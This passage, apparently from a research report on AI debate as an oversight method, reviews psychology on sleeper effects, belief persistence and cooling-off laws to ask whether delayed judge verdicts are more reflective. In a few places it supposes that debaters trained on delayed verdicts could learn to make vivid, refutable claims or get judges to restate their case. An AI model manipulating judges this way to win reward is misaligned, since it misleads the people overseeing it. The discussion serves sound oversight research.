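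*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports that most of Hovland and Weiss's participants could still recall the source of a message, which is why Hovland and Weiss gave up the idea that people simply forget it. The textbook chapter *persuasion and attitude change*, however, describes a comparison between the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* and a nuclear physicist, and says that people could no longer name the source after a month.

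In 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the message's source just before asking for their opinions again. Among people who had heard the message from a distrusted source, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the reminder and rose by 0.11 without it, as expected if the reminder restored the source's influence. However, Kumkale and Albarracín's confidence intervals for the two changes imply an interval of about −0.14 to 0.78 for the difference between them, so this result is only suggestive.

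### Absolute and relative sleeper effects

In an absolute sleeper effect, the message's influence rises over time, while in a relative one it falls, but more slowly than the influence of the same message from a trusted source. The table uses invented figures for the share of people in favour of the car ban, with the control group at 45% both times.

| Pattern | Group | Straight after | Three weeks later |
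|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Distrusted source | 46% | 52% |
| Relative | Trusted source | 60% | 51% |
| Relative | Distrusted source | 50% | 49% |
| Boomerang that wears off | Distrusted source | 38% | 44% |

In the first row, the persuasion effect grows from 1 point to 7. In the relative example, the trusted source's effect falls from 15 points to 6 and the distrusted source's from 5 to 4, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2 although neither source's influence has grown. In the last row, the message first pushed people away and they then drifted back, which looks like a sleeper effect. A team needs the control group to distinguish this from the first row.

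Retention is a poor measure of an absolute sleeper effect. It would be 700% in the first row, and undefined if the immediate effect had been zero. The team should report the change in points instead.

### Why the cue might lose its hold first

After finding that people remembered the source, Hovland and Weiss proposed that the message and the cue become separated in memory, which is called the dissociation account. Hovland and his colleagues wrote in a 1953 book that people "remember what was said without thinking about who said it". The judge could still tell you about the roadworks if you asked, but thinking of the ambulance no longer brings them to mind.

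Pratkanis and colleagues prefer a differential decay account, in which the message and the cue act like two opposing messages that fade at different speeds. If the message starts with M points of influence and the cue with C points in the other direction, the net effect after time t is

net effect = M × 2^(−t/h) − C × 2^(−t/c)

where h and c are their half-lives. Suppose that both start at 12 points, and that the half-life is four weeks for the ambulance story and one week for the reply. The net effect is zero on the day, about 4 points after a week and nearly 6 after two and a half to three weeks. It then shrinks again, to about 3 points after eight weeks, because the story is fading too. If both had the same half-life, they would cancel out at every delay.

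Pratkanis and colleagues take this idea from Miller and Campbell's work on speaking order, in which the first of two opposing messages had the longer-lasting effect. The idea helps explain why a cue seems to produce a sleeper effect mainly when it comes after the message. Under the dissociation account, the order shouldn't matter unless a late cue is easier to detach. But memory tests can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because a cue that someone fails to mention may be gone from memory or just hard to retrieve.

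### A small effect that is hard to reproduce

For decades, researchers had trouble finding the absolute effect. A 1971 review of 13 experiments found little evidence for it. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people and found only the relative effect.

Charles Gruder and others replied in 1978 that most experiments had not tested the sleeper effect fairly. They argued that the message must be persuasive by itself, that the cue must completely cancel the message's effect, and that people must stop associating the two while the message still has some influence. They found sleeper effects only when these conditions held.

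Pratkanis and colleagues then tried to find a procedure that produced the effect reliably. In 16 computerised experiments, 478 people read short messages about products or policies and gave opinions after varying delays within one session. Only 5 of the 26 tests found a significant sleeper effect, and in 4 of those the cue followed the message. Three of the five significant results did not replicate. The effect averaged 0.065 standard deviations when the cue came after the message and about zero (−0.016) when it came before or with the message.

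The seventeenth experiment more closely resembled a debate with a long wait. Students read a 1,000-word article against a four-day working week and underlined its main points. Some then read an editor's note saying that new research had proved the conclusion false, and rated how trustworthy the source was. At first, they agreed with the article about as much as students who had read something unrelated, but six weeks later their agreement had risen. It did not rise when the note came before the article. After six weeks, only 8.4% of the students could recall what the note said, so ordinary forgetting may have mattered more here than in the 1951 experiment.

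Pratkanis and colleagues conclude that the effect is reliable when people note the important arguments, receive the cue after the message, and rate how trustworthy the source is before giving their opinion. But the strong result came from one topic, and Gruder's team had failed to find the effect with a message about turning right at a red light.

Two years earlier, the same four researchers had used the sleeper effect as a cautionary example in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986). They argued that researchers often revise a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts, and then claim too much for that result. The 1988 experiments also involved repeated revisions, but the four reported their failures along with their successes, which makes it easier to see how narrow the conditions for the effect are.

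Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 datasets from 24 reports, with an average delay of over two weeks. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. Agreement with messages that came with a discounting cue rose by 0.08 standard deviations, which is only about 3 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. It rose by the same amount in control groups that had received no message. Overall, they found a relative sleeper effect but no absolute one.

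Results varied widely around this average. Persuasion rose more when the message and the cue both had a strong initial impact, when the cue came last, and when people were more able or motivated to think about the message. In one experiment, it rose by 0.61 standard deviations among people who enjoy thinking hard and fell by 0.17 among people who don't. That experiment was small, and neither change on its own is distinguishable from zero, but the overall pattern is a reason not to assume that careful thinking protects a judge from the sleeper effect.

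### Refuted claims in a debate

No experiment appears to have tested for a sleeper effect in AI debates, so applying this research to them is an inference, but the analogy is fairly close. A rebuttal follows the claim it answers, and the judge reads both carefully. She then decides which debater to believe, which resembles rating a source. Pratkanis and colleagues list a counterargument as one kind of discounting cue.

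A rebuttal also differs from an editor's note in that it gives a reason. The judge may remember the roadworks because they explain what happened to the ambulance. She may also mention them when she justifies her verdict, which could make them harder to forget. And 96% of the data sets in Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis used one-sided messages, so the average of 0.08 is weak evidence about an exchange in which each side makes claims and attacks the other's.

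The second possible cue is the judge's knowledge that each debater argues an assigned side and may not believe it. In a debate, this applies equally to both sides, so forgetting it may barely change the verdict. It could matter more in consultancy, where a judge who forgets that the consultant would have argued for either answer may come to treat its case as sincere advice. But the team would normally tell the judge about the assignment beforehand, and sleeper effects are weaker when the cue comes before the argument.

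Conversely, a debater's apparent expertise could make its weak arguments more persuasive over time. Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, describe a sleeper effect of this kind, which they attribute to people paying more attention to the source than to the arguments. A judge might likewise notice during the debate that an expert-sounding debater has argued badly, but later remember mainly that it sounded like an expert.

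### Warnings, corrections and retractions

Evidence from warnings about fake news is closer to the case of a refuted claim. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) reports an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of 15 news headlines from 1 to 5. Three were false, and a warning labeled each one false, either before, with or after the headline. Two weeks later, 418 people rated headlines again, including the same false ones, without any warnings.

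At first, people who saw an advance warning rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who had not yet seen it, and false headlines that didn't 0.73 points lower. After two weeks, they moderately believed the false headlines again, judging an average of 1.36 of the three to be true. Ratings of true headlines did not change over time, so a general tendency to rate headlines higher in the second session can't easily explain the rise.

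This is the pattern one would fear after a debate, but every participant received a warning at some point, so the experiment can't show how much false belief the warnings were still preventing after two weeks. The effect of an advance warning also didn't last, even though earlier research suggested that it should, so putting the cue before the message is not a dependable protection.

People also regain some belief in myths after being corrected. Grady and colleagues cite 2017 work by Briony Swire and others as an example. People corrected by Corbett and Tangen's AI tutor also drifted back towards their myths after the tenth day, though at two months they still believed them much less than the control group did.

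Other research has found that a retraction can fail from the start. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read an invented news report about the closure of a waterworks. The report first blamed a company for dumping chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. People often keep relying on a claim after it is retracted, which is called the continued influence effect. Hey and colleagues asked whether this happens because people fail to retrieve the retraction or because they never fully removed the claim from their mental picture of the event.

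The report attributed the accusation and the retraction to either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. The sources' credibility affected people's later judgments only if they learned about it before reading the statements, even though those who learned about it afterwards also knew it by the time they judged. Hey and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the incomplete mental picture explanation and against one based only on retrieval. They also mention Swire's work as support for the retrieval account, because retracted claims had more influence on people who remembered the retraction poorly. Both processes may well contribute.

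A debate team should therefore tell judges about the assignment of sides before they read anything. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that late cues produce the strongest sleeper effects. The difference may arise because Pratkanis and colleagues made people rate the source after the cue, which forced them to take the cue into account. If people ignore a late cue, it has no initial effect that could wear off.

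Source labels can lose influence within minutes. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 claims about products, each labelled as coming from either an advertisement or an independent testing institute. The students rated the claims' credibility from −3 to +3 while reading them, and again after about ten minutes of an unrelated memory task. For claims that were plausible in themselves, the credibility gap between the two sources fell from 0.71 points to 0.27.

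But the advertisements had not become more believable. Their average rating went from 0.66 to 0.64, while the institute's fell from 1.37 to 0.91. This is a relative sleeper effect, produced by a trusted source losing its advantage. Students who had forgotten the source also tended to guess that implausible claims came from advertisements. A judge who says after a week that the "no" side told her about the roadworks may be making a similar inference, so her answer is weak evidence that she remembers the exchange.

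Familiarity alone seems unlikely to make a refuted claim more persuasive over time. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. If this happened because they forgot where they had seen it, the effect should grow with time. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) tested the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month, using data from 567 people. On average, they rated repeated statements 4.52 out of 7 for truth and new ones 4.14, but the difference shrank as the delay grew. If the ambulance story gains force, it is more likely because the reply has weakened.

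### When the later verdict could be worse

A delayed verdict is most at risk when a sound but duller rebuttal almost cancels a memorable false claim on the day of the debate. In the numerical example above, two or three weeks is close to the worst length of wait, and the team would have to wait more than 14 weeks for the net effect to fall below one point. If the claim had beaten the rebuttal from the start, more of the change during the wait would be ordinary fading, and the later verdict might be an improvement.

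The same process could also correct a mistake. If the street was open and the reply about the roadworks was false, then as the reply's influence fades, the judge gives the story the weight it deserved. So the team can't tell from the direction of the change which verdict was better, and somebody has to check whether the street was open.

Using delayed verdicts to train debaters would increase the risk. If a debater's reward depends on what the judge remembers three weeks later, an immediate refutation is less of a deterrent. The debater could learn to make vivid claims even when they are likely to be refuted during the debate. This is also an inference, but it follows from the fact that training rewards whatever wins the verdict.

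### Reminding the judge of the rebuttal

If the judge changed her mind because the rebuttal no longer influenced her, a reminder just before the delayed verdict should bring her closer to the view she held on the day of the debate. On the dissociation account, the reminder reconnects the rebuttal with the story. On the differential decay account, the reminder has to renew the rebuttal's influence, so just mentioning that the other side had answered might not be enough. "The other debater said that roadworks had closed the street" would be a safer reminder than "the other debater disputed this story".

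Apart from Kelman and Hovland's result, the nearest evidence comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which covers messages that prepare people for misleading claims. Boosters that strengthened memory helped people resist misinformation for longer. In one experiment, researchers repeated the original message after about ten days and tested people about 30 days after the start. But these people received the message before the misleading claim, and the booster repeated it in full, so a one-line reminder of a rebuttal may do less.

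The reminder must cover both sides, because mentioning only the reply to the ambulance story would give the "no" side an extra turn. The team could summarize each side's main claim in one sentence and the reply to it in another, then have people who don't know the immediate verdicts check that the summary is fair.

The team can then give the reminder to a random half of the debate group. Suppose 46% of the judges favour the ban on the day, and three weeks later the figure is 52% without the reminder and 47% with it. Most of the rise would then depend on the judges not having the replies in mind. With 2,000 judges in each half, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points. If both halves instead reached 52%, forgetting the replies would be a less likely explanation, and the team would have to look for another.

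## Why a verdict lasts: thought, commitment and identity

A reminder can help explain why a judge changed her mind during the wait, but many judges will give the same verdict both times. If the judge of the car-ban debate says yes on the day and again three weeks later, she may have thought the arguments through. She may also be sticking to an answer she already gave, or living among cyclists who agree with her. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, describes similar motives behind both change and resistance: people want a valid understanding, but they also care about how they see themselves and how others will reward or punish them.

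### Why thinking should make an opinion last

The main theoretical reason to treat persistence as a sign of thought comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain why only some persuasion lasts. In the model, people can form an opinion by examining the arguments or by relying on cues, such as a speaker's apparent expertise. How much they examine the arguments, which the model calls elaboration, depends on how able and motivated they are to think. The model predicts that an opinion formed with more elaboration will last longer, stand up better to later attacks and have more influence on behaviour.

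A judge who has thought through the argument about the permit backlog has probably connected it with other things she knows, such as how slowly the city issues parking permits. Any of these could remind her of the argument a week later. A judge who voted yes because one debater sounded like a transport planner has only that impression to rely on.

Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested the prediction in 1992, using a questionnaire that measures need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In one experiment, people with high and low scores saw an advertisement for a telephone answering machine and came to like the product about equally. Two days later, the high scorers had kept more of their favourable opinion. In another experiment, a message changed both groups' beliefs about the safety of a food additive, and a second message then argued the opposite. The high scorers held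 on to their new beliefs better.

Both groups started from about the same opinion, so stronger initial persuasion doesn't explain why the high scorers kept more of it. But nobody can assign a personality trait at random, and people who enjoy thinking may also have better memories or more education. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* found that need for cognition was also related to persistence in a field experiment, which suggests that the pattern isn't confined to the laboratory, though differences in memory or education could explain that result too.

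Resistance to a second message is also an awkward measure of thoughtfulness, because a reflective person should reject a bad reply but accept a good one. The high scorers might have been defending their belief rather than weighing the reply. People who fend off an attack on their opinion can become more certain of it, mainly when they have thought hard about the attack. The elaboration likelihood model allows for this because it counts biased thinking as elaboration too. A judge can spend a week thinking about why the "no" side must be wrong and end up with a verdict that is firm but not reflective.

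### Agreement in front of an observer

Herbert Kelman, who ran the reminder experiment with Hovland, studied whether people who express agreement actually believe what they say. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes a 1953 experiment in which seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their own opinions. The instructions strongly encouraged some students to agree and guaranteed them an attractive reward for it, but gave others much more freedom. The students under pressure agreed more in their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer students had changed their minds more.

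In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) divided influence into three processes. In compliance, people go along with someone to gain a reward or approval. In identification, they adopt an opinion because it belongs to a relationship or role that matters to their identity. In internalization, they adopt it because it fits their own values.

To test this, he had Black first-year college students listen to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over things the students needed, another as someone they would like to resemble, and a third as credible. The fourth, included for comparison, had little of any of these qualities. The students then completed three questionnaires. They expected the speaker to see the first. The second was private, but the speaker was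 still fresh in their minds. The third came one to three weeks later in a different setting. The table shows when the students' opinions reflected the message.

| Speaker's main quality | Speaker sees the answers | Private, speaker in mind | Later, in a different setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over rewards | Yes | No | No |
| Attractiveness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

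The results matched Kelman's predictions, but the private questionnaire had already separated belief from compliance before any delay. The last questionnaire was given later and in a different setting, so the attractive speaker's influence might have faded with time regardless of the setting. Ordinary fading doesn't easily explain why the credible speaker's influence remained, though.

A delayed re-judging test may change much less about the judge's situation. The same team might write to her, pay her again and begin by mentioning the debate she read last week. They would still be observing her, and the debate would be back in her mind. If she said yes the first time because she thought the researchers wanted her to, she would have the same reason to say it again, and waiting a week would not reveal that reason.

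An opinion can pass Kelman's test without coming from good reasons. In *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961), he says that internalization is not necessarily rational. His example is an authoritarian person who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world. That person believes them sincerely and would express them with nobody watching. Internalization therefore includes both a judge who has weighed the hospital objection and one who had made up her mind before reading anything because she dislikes cars.

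### Sticking to an answer, even someone else's

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether lasting opinions need good reasons by giving people opinions they had never held. Their paper, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a method called choice blindness. In the first of two experiments, 140 people stated their views on political issues. The researchers secretly changed some answers to the opposite position, then showed them to the participants as their own. Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to give arguments for it.

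1Cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), a summary of both experiments, reports that half of the participants accepted the false answers as their own. When participants rated the issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and the shift was larger among those who had argued for them. Participants had no new evidence about the issues, only a mistaken belief about what they already thought and, in one group, arguments they had just made up to support the false answers.

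This makes it harder to treat persistence as a sign of reflection. Giving arguments, a form of elaboration, made the change larger, as the elaboration likelihood model would suggest, but people were defending a mistake. According to 1Cademy, people who did better on a test of analytical thinking were more likely to notice and correct the altered answers, so thought also offered some protection. Once people had accepted a false answer, the length of their arguments was unrelated to how far their opinion moved. This counts against the idea that each extra minute of reasoning fixes an opinion more firmly.

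Rahman and colleagues asked their judges to write a justification after each verdict. This seems a sensible way to encourage care, but if a debater has just tricked the judge, writing a justification may also make her more likely to keep the verdict. She no longer needs to remember the ambulance story to stand by it, because she now has reasons in her own words.

A choice can also shift preferences without any deception. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them, and then rate them again. People rated a destination more favourably after choosing it and less favourably after rejecting it. The shift was still there two and a half to three years later.

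Sharot and colleagues report that existing preferences could not account for the shift in ratings and that it occurred only when people made the choice themselves. Existing preferences were a possible explanation because someone who gives Greece and Thailand the same score but picks Greece may have liked Greece slightly more all along. Her next rating could show this even if the choice had changed nothing. The choices were also hypothetical, so memories of an enjoyable holiday could not explain the shift.

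A judge who is almost undecided about the car ban still has to choose a side in her immediate verdict, and choosing may make her a little more favourable to that side. Her second verdict would then be stable partly because the team had asked for a first one. The team could measure this effect by adding a group that gives no immediate verdict, but this would not show whether any particular judge had good reasons for her answer.

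Beliefs can also survive the loss of the evidence that produced them. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. In a 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, some people read case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting that they make worse ones. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the cases. Readers still tended to believe the relationship they had read about, and more strongly if they had written an explanation for it. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers would make better firefighters still has that explanation after the evidence is discredited.

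In belief perseverance, people can keep a belief while fully aware that the evidence for it was false. This differs from a sleeper effect, in which the reason for distrusting a message loses its influence. A judge might accept that roadworks held up the ambulance but keep the theory she built on the story, that private cars slow emergency services. The theory may be true, but she no longer has the evidence that convinced her of it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that a correction works better when it supplies another explanation in place of the false one. Learning about the roadworks gives the judge another explanation for the late ambulance, but nothing to replace her general theory.

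*Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes a belief that lasted without any argument behind it. The researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it, and they were still eating fewer egg-salad sandwiches four months later. Most of the others did not accept the suggestion, so the method is unreliable, but a belief that lasts four months and changes what people eat would pass most tests of persistence.

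### The judge's friends

Identity could make a verdict last for a different reason. Two judges might both vote for the ban. One cycles to work with friends who want fewer cars, and over the next few weeks she hears new arguments for her verdict and gets approval for holding it. The other drives a delivery van, and his colleagues tell him every day why the ban would be a disaster. Her verdict would be more likely to last than his, whatever their reasons for voting yes.

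Persuasion towards a group's view does not necessarily last longer than persuasion away from it, though that is the obvious prediction. If daily life simply pulls everyone back to the group's usual opinion, both fade at the same rate. Suppose a group of cyclists typically rates the ban 70 out of 100, and the distance from 70 halves every week. One debate moves a cyclist from 70 down to 45, and another debate moves a second cyclist from 70 up to 95. After a week, each has lost half of the shift, and they are at 57.5 and 82.5. But with 50 as the dividing line between no and yes, the first cyclist has gone from no back to yes, while the second has said yes throughout.

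The same holds for a comparison with a control group. Let m be the group's usual rating, x the rating of a judge straight after the debate, and c the rating of a control from the same group. After t weeks,

judge's rating = m + (x − m) × 2^(−t)

control's rating = m + (c − m) × 2^(−t)

persuasion effect = (x − c) × 2^(−t)

The group's usual rating cancels out, so retention is the same in both directions even though one verdict held and the other reversed. A team that counts only verdicts could conclude that identity protects persuasion towards the group, when people have only drifted back to where they started. Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern.

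Retention differs only if the group responds to the change that the debate produced. If an undecided cyclist mentions at lunch that she now supports the ban, the group may encourage her and give her more reasons, which makes the effect last or even grow. If she says she now opposes it, they may argue with her. An undecided participant in the control condition says nothing and gets neither response. This version of the identity account predicts that changes towards the group's view decay more slowly than changes away from it, especially among people whose opinion did not yet match their group's.

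Some evidence suggests that social support helps opinions last. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman played people a message about a new science education programme. One version linked support for the programme to groups the listeners admired, and opposition to groups they disliked. Another explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility. Opinions formed from the first version depended more on listeners having the speaker in mind, and were less flexible and less likely to extend to other issues. They seemed to need outside support, which daily life among like-minded people can provide.

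Theodore Newcomb's study of women who had become more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s covers a much longer period. Twenty-five years later, most of them were still liberal, and those with liberal husbands and friends were more likely to be. This fits the account well, but the women chose their husbands and friends. Those with the firmest liberal convictions may have looked for liberal company, so the company may partly be a result of the convictions it seems to explain.

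After a month, a slightly smaller share of the effect remained in the US study of election chatbots than in the British study of AI and policy views. This may be because Trump supporters' friends weakened a small shift towards Harris, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be confident of that.

Other results count against a strong version of the account. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who said the belief was important to their identity, and the average reduction held for two months. In Coppock and colleagues' experiment, libertarian newspaper articles shifted the views of Democrats, Republicans and independents by similar amounts. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who were more involved in politics were no better at correcting the false answers and no less likely to change their opinions afterwards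 (1Cademy).

None of these results directly tests the prediction about decay. A political identity can fail to prevent persuasion during the debate and still weaken its effect later. To test this with the car ban, a team would need to measure what each judge's friends think of the ban before the debate, randomly assign the direction of persuasion, and compare how much of the change lasts in each direction. The team would also have to check whether judges talked about the ban with their friends, who can't respond to a change of mind that nobody mentions.

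### When persuasion leaves little time to think

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the re-survey, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had, although the elaboration likelihood model seems to predict that persuasion with so little time for scrutiny fades sooner.

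This is only a weak argument against the model, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not directly measure how much people thought. The long messages may have given people more to think about. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to human length and speed, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by almost 12 points out of 100. But people felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so the feeling of learning is poor evidence of careful scrutiny.

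It is also unclear why more claims persuaded people more. Each claim may have added a little, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to a given person. People may also have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. In that case the number is a cue, and under the elaboration likelihood model its effect should fade soonest. Comparing retention after conversations with the fast and the slowed-down AI would be a fairer test than comparing AI with people, because the effect remaining after conversations with people was too small to distinguish from zero.

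Until someone does this, a debate team shouldn't assume that a wait will filter out persuasion by sheer volume.

### Corrected beliefs without better judgment

If a lasting change of mind came from learning to weigh evidence, that learning might also help people judge new claims. Rani and colleagues tested this with news headlines and images, half real and half AI-generated. In three sessions over four weeks, people judged four items alone, discussed each one with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. They then judged new items without help. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed every session and passed the attention checks.

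Accuracy was about 21 points higher with the AI's help. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and when they started with the right one, they kept it in 99%. But their accuracy on new items at the start of a session did not improve. By the fourth week it was 6.8 points lower than in the first session, with an interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Accuracy on new items judged right after using the AI fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

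The decline is less certain than the lack of improvement. No control group did the same task without AI, so tiredness, boredom or a harder set of items could have contributed. The larger drop came straight after the AI conversations and had partly disappeared by the start of the next session, which Rani and colleagues take as a sign of short-term reliance or fatigue. When they prepared the experiment, they removed the items that the AI got wrong, so participants had little reason to check its answers and little practice in recognising when to distrust it.

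Some people nevertheless felt they were learning. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 as starting out sceptical of the AI and ending up confident in what it had taught them. A judge who says after a debate that she now understands transport policy much better may also be sincere but mistaken.

In one exploratory result, people were less accurate in conversations about fake items when the AI played devil's advocate. But this rests on only six cases and is one of dozens of correlations the researchers calculated. A debate also has a second AI to answer the devil's advocate, so the result is weak evidence of how judges would do there.

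Rani and colleagues did not measure how long the corrected beliefs lasted, because they excluded items that people had seen before. But beliefs stayed corrected in the conspiracy experiment, so together the two studies suggest that an AI can give someone a correct and lasting belief without making her better at judging the next claim. A judge might still hold a sound view of the car ban a month later but be no better prepared for a debate about parking charges. That wouldn't prove that her view of the ban was unreflective, since a person can understand one question well without getting better at judging other questions.

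The more often reasoned verdicts last compared with others, the more strongly a lasting verdict suggests reasoning. Suppose half of the yes verdicts on the car ban come from weighing the reasons and half from commitment or identity. If 90% of the reasoned verdicts and 80% of the others last three weeks, 53% of the surviving verdicts are reasoned, up from 50% before the wait. If only 40% of the others last, the figure is 69%. Nobody appears to have measured these rates for AI debates, and the experiments on false answers and holiday choices make it unwise to assume that unreasoned verdicts fade much faster.

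## Cooling-off periods and the authority of the later judgment

Consumer law uses delay to protect people from persuasion. In many countries, someone who signs for new windows after two hours with a salesman at her kitchen table can cancel within a few days. This right is based on the assumption that her later judgment deserves more weight than the one she made at the table. A team running AI debates makes the same assumption if it treats the delayed verdict as the better one.

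### Three days or fourteen

The Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives US buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at their home, workplace or dormitory, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room. The FTC's summary specifies business days and sales of more than $25. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports that witnesses at the hearings before the rule described salesmen who would not leave and buyers too polite to throw them out. Senator Frank Moss argued that high pressure would become pointless if a purchase had to make as much sense to the buyer after reflection as during the sales pitch.

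The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives buyers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from contracts they made online or away from the seller's premises. For goods, the period starts on delivery, so buyers can check that the goods work before deciding whether to keep them. The American three-day period starts with the sale. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, which Sovern summarises, 81.8% of buyers said their goods arrived after the three days were over, so they had time to reconsider but could not inspect what they had bought.

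Both periods are short compared with how long AI persuasion lasts. Based on the decay curves for AI conversations, about four-fifths or more of the effect would remain after three days, and more than half after 14.

### Why few buyers cancel

In 2010, Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of the businesses giving notice, 35% said no buyer ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. The 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers found nobody who had used the rule.

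Perhaps hardly anyone cancelled because most buyers were content. In 1981, 78.3% said they were very satisfied. The right to cancel might also have improved sellers' behaviour. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), Sovern acknowledged that businesses may offer better deals because buyers can back out. He had been more doubtful in 2014, because sellers have little to fear from a right that hardly anyone uses. Some buyers may not have known they could cancel. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said nobody had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person. But the sellers chose whether to mention the right, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

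Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, argues that a cooling-off period gives sellers a reason to seek agreements that will outlast it. He cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that some sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. People like to be consistent with what they have written, and cancelling takes effort and means going back on their own decision, so Hoeppner predicts that too few buyers will do it. His prediction comes from behavioural research and economic theory, but Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, reports a study that fits it, in which customers with a cooling-off period kept their choice even when they thought the alternative was better.

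Hoeppner proposes reversing the default, so that the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it. Delayed re-judging already resembles this, because the judge has to answer the question again. If a team instead told the judge "your verdict stands unless you tell us otherwise", it would mostly measure inertia. Debaters trained on delayed verdicts would have the same incentive as Hoeppner's sellers. A debater might learn to get the judge to put its case in her own words, as the sellers got customers to fill in the form.

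### Unfair offers after ten minutes and after a day

Bargaining experiments show the effect of time more clearly than contract cancellations, which involve paperwork and sometimes an awkward telephone call. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers even though they lose money by doing so, and anger seems to be one reason.

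Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play an ultimatum game over 10 euros in pairs. Half of the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, then filled in a questionnaire. The others filled in the questionnaire, which took about ten minutes, between seeing the offer and deciding. Without the delay, responders accepted none of the 1-euro offers and 16% of the 2-euro offers. With the delay, they accepted 66% and 75%, respectively. The published abstract of 2011 gives similar acceptance rates for low offers, under 20% without the delay and 60% to 80% after it.

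These effects are very large for ten minutes of filling in forms. But each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received a low offer, so the percentages are rough.

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008; journal version 2015) used a longer wait and found a much smaller effect. Its 1,250 participants played online for 10 tokens, and the proposer could offer either an even split or 8 to 2. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, then learned that they could reconsider. An email 24 hours later took them back to the decision. Each token was worth one euro in cash for some participants, while others got a lottery ticket per token with the same expected value and a small chance of winning 500 euros. The table shows the results for the 8-to-2 offers.

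| Payment | Responders | Rejected at first | Rejected a day later | Reject, then accept | Accept, then reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% | 11 | 3 |
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% | 9 | 6 |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes feel high, as they did with the lottery. But rejections fell only about 4 percentage points more with the lottery than with cash, and by a rough calculation that difference has a margin of error of 10 points. The fall with the lottery is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.029). No group reconsidered straight away, so nobody knows how many would have switched without the night's sleep. Overall, 14% of responders changed their answer, about what one would expect from asking the same hard question twice.

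In both experiments, acceptance appeared to increase with time, but by different amounts. Chance may have exaggerated the first result. The experiments also differed in that Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered when the delay began, whereas the online responders had. Oechssler and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, and that the true effect of cooling off could therefore be larger. If this reluctance explains the difference, a judge who waits before giving any verdict could behave quite differently from one who gives a verdict and then waits.

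It is also unclear whether the later answers were better. Economists tend to regard them as more rational because they earned the responders more money, but someone who turns down 2 euros because the split is unfair may be acting on a principle she would defend at any time. Grimm and Mengel themselves ask what the immediate decision reflected, given that nobody was rushing the responders, if the delayed one reflects what people really want.

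### Preferences that shift to fit the decision

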